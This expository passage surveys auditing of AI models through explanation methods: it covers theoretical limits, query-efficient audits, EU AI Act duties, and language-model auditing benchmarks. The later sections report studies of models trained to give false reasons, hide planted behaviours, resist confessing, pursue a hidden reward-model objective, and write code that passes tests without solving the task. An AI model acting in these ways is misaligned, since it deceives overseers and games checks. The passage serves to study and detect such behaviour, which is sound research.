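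A company could offer larger regions, but a simple rule may then stop matching the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an artificial dataset of three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear rule on a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the cases, which is 1 in 19,683 for d = 10.

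Real features are often correlated, so regions may contain more cases than these examples suggest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that an image heatmap is so specific to one picture that the linear rule it implies would hardly work on any other, but they did not measure this. They consider Anchors auditable on tables with few features, because the method searches for large regions in such data.

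### What a low loss leaves open

A low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations. For example, a region that contains only the applicant's case has zero loss but explains nothing.

Two rules based on different reasons can also match the same decisions. Suppose, within one region, everyone from a certain postcode has also changed jobs recently. A rule based on the job change and a rule based on the postcode have the same loss, even if the model uses only the postcode. A provider could therefore supply the job-change rule without intending to mislead. To tell the rules apart, the auditor has to change the postcode alone and run the model again. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues sets a further limit, which applies even when an honest provider computes SHAP or Integrated Gradients correctly.

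### When explanations save queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) instead assumes that the company answers truthfully. The auditor chooses the inputs and uses the explanations to test the model.

The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as pen markings on an X-ray. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a pair, and the pair is responsive if the model gives them different answers. The model is sensitive to the feature if at least one responsive pair exists.

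Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If 1% of pairs are responsive, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This works for any kind of model. Yadav and colleagues asked whether explanations reduce the testing needed for two simple kinds of model, assuming the auditor knows which kind the company uses.

If a linear classifier comes with counterfactual explanations, an auditor can check whether it uses a feature with a single query. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received a different answer. Suppose a classifier says "yes" when 3x₁ + 0x₂ + 4x₃ − 10 is positive. For the input (5, 7, 5), the nearest point on the boundary is (2, 7, 1). The difference, (3, 0, 4), is proportional to the weights, so the second feature, which did not change, has a weight of zero. One explanation is enough for every input because the boundary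 of a linear classifier has the same direction everywhere. A neural network's boundary can bend, so this result does not apply to the pneumonia classifier.

Anchors may not help an auditor of a linear classifier at all. An anchor guarantees the same answer throughout a region, but that region may lie entirely on the side of the input away from the decision boundary, so the auditor learns nothing about where the boundary is. Typical anchors were more useful in an experiment on income data, where the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the classifier's weights to the same accuracy.

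**Decision paths** list the conditions that led a decision tree to its answer. The auditor looks for the feature on the path and, if it is missing, changes another value to explore a new branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees and found much lower averages. These are the results for the deepest trees:

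| Data | Feature | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees contained the feature, so the figures show only how quickly an auditor finds a feature that is present. An auditor may have to explore every branch to establish that a tree never uses it. The auditor could also wrongly conclude that the feature affects the answers, because a tree can split on gender and give the same answers on both sides. A responsive pair would confirm that the feature matters.

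### If the company may not be truthful

Yadav and colleagues also consider what happens if the company is not honest, as they otherwise assume. If it answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. They suggest a procedural solution, in which a trusted third party holds the model and answers the queries.

A company may have to give correct decisions, for instance because the auditor already knows some of them, but could still supply false explanations. The auditor can check an anchor by sampling n inputs from its region and counting how many get the promised answer. If τ is the true share and τ̂ the measured one,

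P(|τ − τ̂| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Δ²n)

Under this formula, an auditor needs about 18,400 inputs for a single anchor to measure the share to within 0.01 with 95% certainty. Testing 299 random pairs takes 598 queries and answers the auditor's actual question. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who suspect dishonesty to ignore anchors and test pairs.

Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, since a single query shows whether the answer changes. It is harder to establish whether a closer input would also change it. The auditor can sample points nearer to the original, and any point that gets a different answer proves the explanation wrong, but when there are many features, failing to find such a point is only weak evidence that none exists.

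An explanation from a distrusted company can still be useful as a lead. If it points to the postcode and the auditor then finds a responsive pair, that pair is evidence regardless of what prompted the search, provided that the decisions are genuine. A reassuring explanation is harder to check, because the auditor would have to search for responsive pairs that may not exist.

### What regulators and certifiers conclude

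Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), in its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), calls the secure and reliable use of post hoc explanation methods in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection "questionable", though it considers them valuable for research and for improving models. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a news report on the white paper, mentions two of the difficulties: methods disagree with one another, and explanations can be manipulated.

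The distinction between improving a model and assessing it is sensible. If a heatmap misleads a developer, they lose some time and can run another test. But an assessor who accepts a misleading heatmap may approve a faulty product, and the company that supplied the heatmap has no reason to point out the mistake.

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew both explainable AI and certification. Some expected explanations to play only a minor role in certification, because the methods are not robust enough or performance thresholds matter more. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to use them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated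 property. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

Two interviewees described a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct. This assumption may fail because an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer acted in good faith. Fresz and colleagues conclude that either manufacturers must guarantee that their explanations are correct, which current methods hardly allow, or certifiers must examine how manufacturers produced them. The second option requires certifiers to have expertise in explanation methods, which they have not needed before.

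The researchers interviewed experts from their own networks in early 2024, so the study shows which arguments practitioners make but not how common each view is.

### What more access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving the auditor more access as the only way forward, but leave open exactly what access is necessary. Query access already removes one obstacle, because an auditor who can choose inputs can create a second case in a region instead of waiting for one to turn up, although an invented case may be unrealistic. Query access is also enough for a direct test, such as swapping the tag.

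An auditor with white-box access doesn't need the company's explanations. The auditor can compute and check heatmaps independently, and switch off neurons that respond to the tag. The auditor then doesn't have to trust that the company reported its explanations truthfully, but the methods still have the same limits.

The auditor also has to make sure the company has handed over the model it actually uses. The auditor can run the supplied model on past cases and compare its answers with the decisions the company issued at the time. A mismatch would reveal a different model or version, while a match on many cases would make a substitution less likely.

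### What EU law asks for

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports, and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the stated reason was that technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The dates now in force are:

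| Provision | What it requires | Kind of explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems inform the organisations that use them | Mainly global: how the system works and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| Article 50 | Disclosure, such as machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | None: it does not ask why a model gave an answer | 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
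| Article 86 | Organisations explain individual decisions to the people affected | Local: one decision | 2 August 2026, but only for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article is unchanged in the amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it is uncertain how far anyone can rely on the right before then.

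Article 86 does not prescribe a method of explanation. An attribution could help identify the main elements of a decision, but it cannot describe the system's role, which also depends on what staff did with its output. A rejected borrower might learn more from a counterfactual statement, such as "with one fewer missed payment, we would have approved the loan". A patient diagnosed with the help of the pneumonia classifier may have no right under Article 86, because a system that is high-risk only as a medical device falls under Annex I.

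*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev for organisations that use AI, describes the two duties as linked. The provider supplies general information under Article 13, and the lender or employer uses it to explain a single decision. An error in the provider's information can therefore reach the applicant through a lender that repeats it in good faith.

The Act gives authorities more ways to check such explanations than it gives applicants. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has violated fundamental rights, the responsible authority can request technical testing under Article 77. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors, order companies to provide access and explanations, and fine them for misleading answers. The Commission can request access to general-purpose models, including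 their source code. An applicant who doubts an explanation can complain to a market surveillance authority, but Article 86 gives them no right to test the model.

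## Do these methods help auditors of language models?

A pneumonia classifier returns one score for each radiograph, whereas a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an auditor has many outputs to explain. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters, and an auditor suspects that one clinic's letterhead makes the model more likely to call a case urgent. If the model replies with a single word, AttnLRP can estimate how much each token in the letter contributed to that word. If the model writes a page of advice, the auditor first has to choose which of several hundred tokens to explain, and the advice as a whole may convey urgency even if no single token does.

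The auditor can also ask the model why it called the case urgent. This takes one query and no access to the internals, so a white-box tool is worth using only if it reveals something that questioning does not. But the model could cite the patient's symptoms even if it relied on the letterhead. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) points out that many evaluations of white-box tools don't check whether questioning alone would have exposed the behaviour. Without that check, a tool can seem to succeed when its user merely asked better questions.

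They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, for someone who already has that input, some example answers and the model's own explanation. If I is 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, the gain is zero. The limit applies to ideal predictors, so a real auditor who has overlooked something in the examples could still benefit from a tool that repeats it.

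### Relevance patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find the components of a language model that matter for an answer. For example, the prompt "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". They run the model on this prompt and on a second one with the names swapped, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This requires a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output, but the estimate is unreliable where the gradient poorly predicts the effect of the actual change.

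Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a_original) · ρ

The activations a come from the two runs, and ρ is the component's relevance divided by its original activation. Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. It uses rules like those in CP-LRP and AttnLRP for attention, layer normalisation and products. It treats the non-linear part of each activation function as a constant.

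In the small network from earlier sections, RelP with the positive-only rule is more accurate than attribution patching for one input and less accurate for the other. At (3, 1), replacing x₁ with zero lowers the output by 7. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 9 because the gradient for x₁ is 3. RelP correctly predicts a fall of 7 because x₁ has a relevance of 7 and therefore a coefficient of 7/3. Replacing x₂ with zero raises the output by 1, which attribution patching predicts correctly, but RelP predicts a fall of 1. Users of RelP should therefore check their chosen rules against real patching on a few components.

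Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran this check on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Ben. For the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 Large, an older language model, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in seven other models, though the gains were smaller for attention layers. In a separate grammar task, RelP was about as good as Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps, at finding the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that mattered.

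These tests used single-token answers and ready-made pairs of prompts. An auditor of the referral model could make such a pair by changing the letterhead, but running the model on both letters would already show whether the answer changes. RelP would add an estimate of which components contribute to any change.

### Predicting decisions from ten examples

Zhong and colleagues tested whether RelP and other tools help someone predict what a model will do. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights, each to apply its own hidden rule. Each model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. The input describes the case in ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields.

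A third of the models learned to answer without giving reasons. Another third learned to give true reasons, and the rest learned to give false ones that cite only fields the rule doesn't use. The researchers obtained reasons by having the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because".

The auditor in this experiment was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 saw ten random cases with the model's answers, along with the output of at most one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table shows the percentage of answers it predicted correctly:

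| Evidence besides the ten cases | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing, but a program searches for decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

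The logit lens, circuit tracing and SAE features did not reliably help auditors. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the model into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Circuit tracing follows how transcoder features influence one another, from the input to the answer.

Explanations from truthful models were the most useful evidence, but explanations from untruthful models were worse than having none. When the model gave false reasons, the auditor wrongly named one of the cited fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. RelP scored lower than truthful models' explanations, but its accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions. This makes it more dependable than the model's own explanations, because a real auditor doesn't know whether a model is truthful.

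The last row of the table weakens the case for internal access. The program in that row used only the ten cases. It generated 200,000 possible trees and took a vote among those that fitted the cases. When the models gave false reasons, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program had an advantage because it was designed around the fact that the rule was a decision tree, but its result shows that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the ten cases.

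RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For models without reasons, it raised the F1-score for naming the fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-field rules, the F1-score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. To predict answers, the auditor also has to work out the thresholds, and can't tell from a high score for "price" whether the limit is $20,000 or $40,000.

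RelP led by about ten points when the auditor had only three cases, and its lead shrank as the number of cases grew. Someone with white-box access can usually run a model as often as they like, so they would rarely be limited to ten random cases. Zhong and colleagues established which fields actually mattered by varying each one 10,000 times while holding the others fixed. An auditor who can do the same has less need for attribution scores.

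### Fields that are present and fields that decide

To find out why most of the tools failed, the team analysed the importance scores each tool gave to five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
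| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by how distinctive they are | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For instance, one model said yes only to used cars. When the input described a white, used BMW, the SAE output included features for car brands, the BMW brand and the car's condition. All of these were in the text, but only the condition affected the answer. A successful probe has the same limitation, since it shows that a model encodes information without showing that the model uses it. RelP gave its highest score, 7.85, to the condition, but the price scored almost as high, at 6.82, so an auditor would need several cases to tell which of the two determined the answer.

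The SAE figures partly reflect the quality of the feature labels, because the researchers counted how often the labels mentioned each field. The SAEs were also trained on Gemma before it learned the hidden rules. Mixing general text into Gemma's later training, which might have kept the model closer to the original, did not make the SAEs more useful.

The team also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor. After 78 attempts, the best version was one to two points more accurate than RelP alone, and the agent had found no new kind of signal.

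The benchmark favours attribution because every relevant property has its own name and place in the input. A model reading a referral letter might instead respond to the writer's tone, which is spread over many tokens. The models tested are also small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Searching for a behaviour without a lead

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

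Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, then listed ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, and the team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, Haiku succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool had a success rate of 58.0% and required only querying the model. A helper model writes many different openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text instead of answering in a chat. When Haiku had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used the tool in two thirds of the investigations. Much of the gain therefore came from automating the search for varied prompts.

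The effect of the white-box tools depended on how a model had learned its behaviour and how much it resisted confessing. Some models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Among the less resistant models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and made little difference for those trained on conversations. Among the more resistant models, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points for both kinds of training.

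SAEs clearly helped in one case. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, Haiku found this in 1 of 16 investigations. SAE features about regulation and AI governance led Haiku to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. But internal access was not essential, because two of the query-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

In another case, Haiku had useful evidence but did not use it. The model it was auditing wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The model's SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Tools can also distract the investigator. One tool added a vector to the model's activations to try to make it more honest. The model then often claimed to have faults it did not have, and the overall success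 rate fell to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the investigator's conclusions. They think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable. Their results therefore measure how well Haiku used each tool, and a stronger model or a human expert might do better with the same output.

### The hidden-objective audit

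The best-known success for SAEs in an audit comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Human teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques used and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

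Four teams are too few to measure how much SAEs contributed, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can repeat it. Single agents found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because they settled on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were both key to success.

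This supports using SAEs as a source of leads, but Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so they may succeed less often in other audits. Auditors can also check much more when they have access to the training data. For example, if an SAE feature suggests a strange preference, they can look for documents that might have caused it.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

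Planted behaviours provide a known answer, but auditors mostly want to explain behaviour that nobody intended. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected such behaviour from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for unexpected answers, then edited the prompt and ran the model again to find out what had caused them.

For example, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong output range for a short program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). For the inputs 10 and 2, 26 of its 30 answers gave the range as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, which is good evidence that the original names had caused it.

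The team turned thousands of these experiments into questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as a yes and a change of at most 15 as a no. A second AI model saw the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability of a yes. It could also consult one of three tools:

- **An activation oracle:** a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
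- **A natural-language autoencoder:** a model trained to describe activations in words.
- **An SAE:** a list of the most active features at chosen tokens, with their labels.

The table gives the AUC for 1,294 questions about Gemma:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
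| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers tried different settings and prompts and repeated the test on another model, but found no benefit.

The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the cause for only three of 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour. In one case, the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had filled in the channel name "xqc" when the user had not given one, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor inferred that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions,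 it had identified where the name came from.

All three tools read activations. The study excluded activation patching and other interventions because they come close to running the experiment itself, and it did not test attribution. Its negative result therefore does not contradict RelP's gain on the hidden decision rules, but it also does not show whether RelP would help with natural behaviour.

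### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models about their own behavior. In one test, a user described a dispute, gave an opinion about who was at fault, and asked for a verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would have been different without the user's opinion. The verdict would have been different in half of the cases.

Qwen3-8B's answer was yes in every case and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B's was always no, so their answers gave no information about when the opinion had mattered. The team then trained both models on the results of thousands of prompt edits from other conversations. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B detected 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and raised a false alarm in 9% of the others. The larger model still detected only 11%, but raised no false alarms.

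This improvement does not mean that Qwen3-8B learned to inspect its own workings, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. The result was the same when the two models swapped roles. An earlier study of the same models found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question is not settled. For now, an auditor has little reason to give a model's account of itself more weight than a prediction from another model trained on data about it.

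The team also trained models to give longer explanations of their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong. An auditor can still test such claims. For example, if a model says that chest pain made a case urgent, the auditor can remove the chest pain from the referral letter and check whether the model still rates the case as urgent.

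### Why the results differ

Whether a tool helps depends partly on the question. An SAE feature labelled "AI regulation" can give an investigator with no leads a place to begin, but it does not show that a particular sentence caused an answer. Even as a source of leads, such tools may be less valuable than they seem, because a model can sometimes guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues took four odd behaviours that other researchers had explained with a natural-language autoencoder. They described the behaviours, but not the causes, to two older AI models. The models' first three guesses included the correct cause at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included.

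White-box tools, which require access to a model's internals, are most useful when an auditor can't simply change the input and run the model again. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so. It is also hardest to check whether the tools are right in these cases.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also make it unusually easy to find. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject tends to leave traces of that subject in its activations, even during unrelated conversations. A tool can then reveal the behaviour by showing this out-of-place subject. Behaviour that arises naturally usually depends on something in the current prompt, so auditors have no such anomaly to notice.

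Szablewski and colleagues measured how much auditing tools' success depends on the way a habit is trained into a model. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They taught each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often. The success rates of four white-box tools, including activation oracles, still varied widely between versions of the same habit. SAEs gave so little useful information that the team left them out of the main results.

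Habits were often harder to detect when the team mixed them into a model's ordinary training data than when it added them afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. These models had only about one billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. An auditor choosing a tool should still check whether it has found the same habit in models that learned it in different ways.
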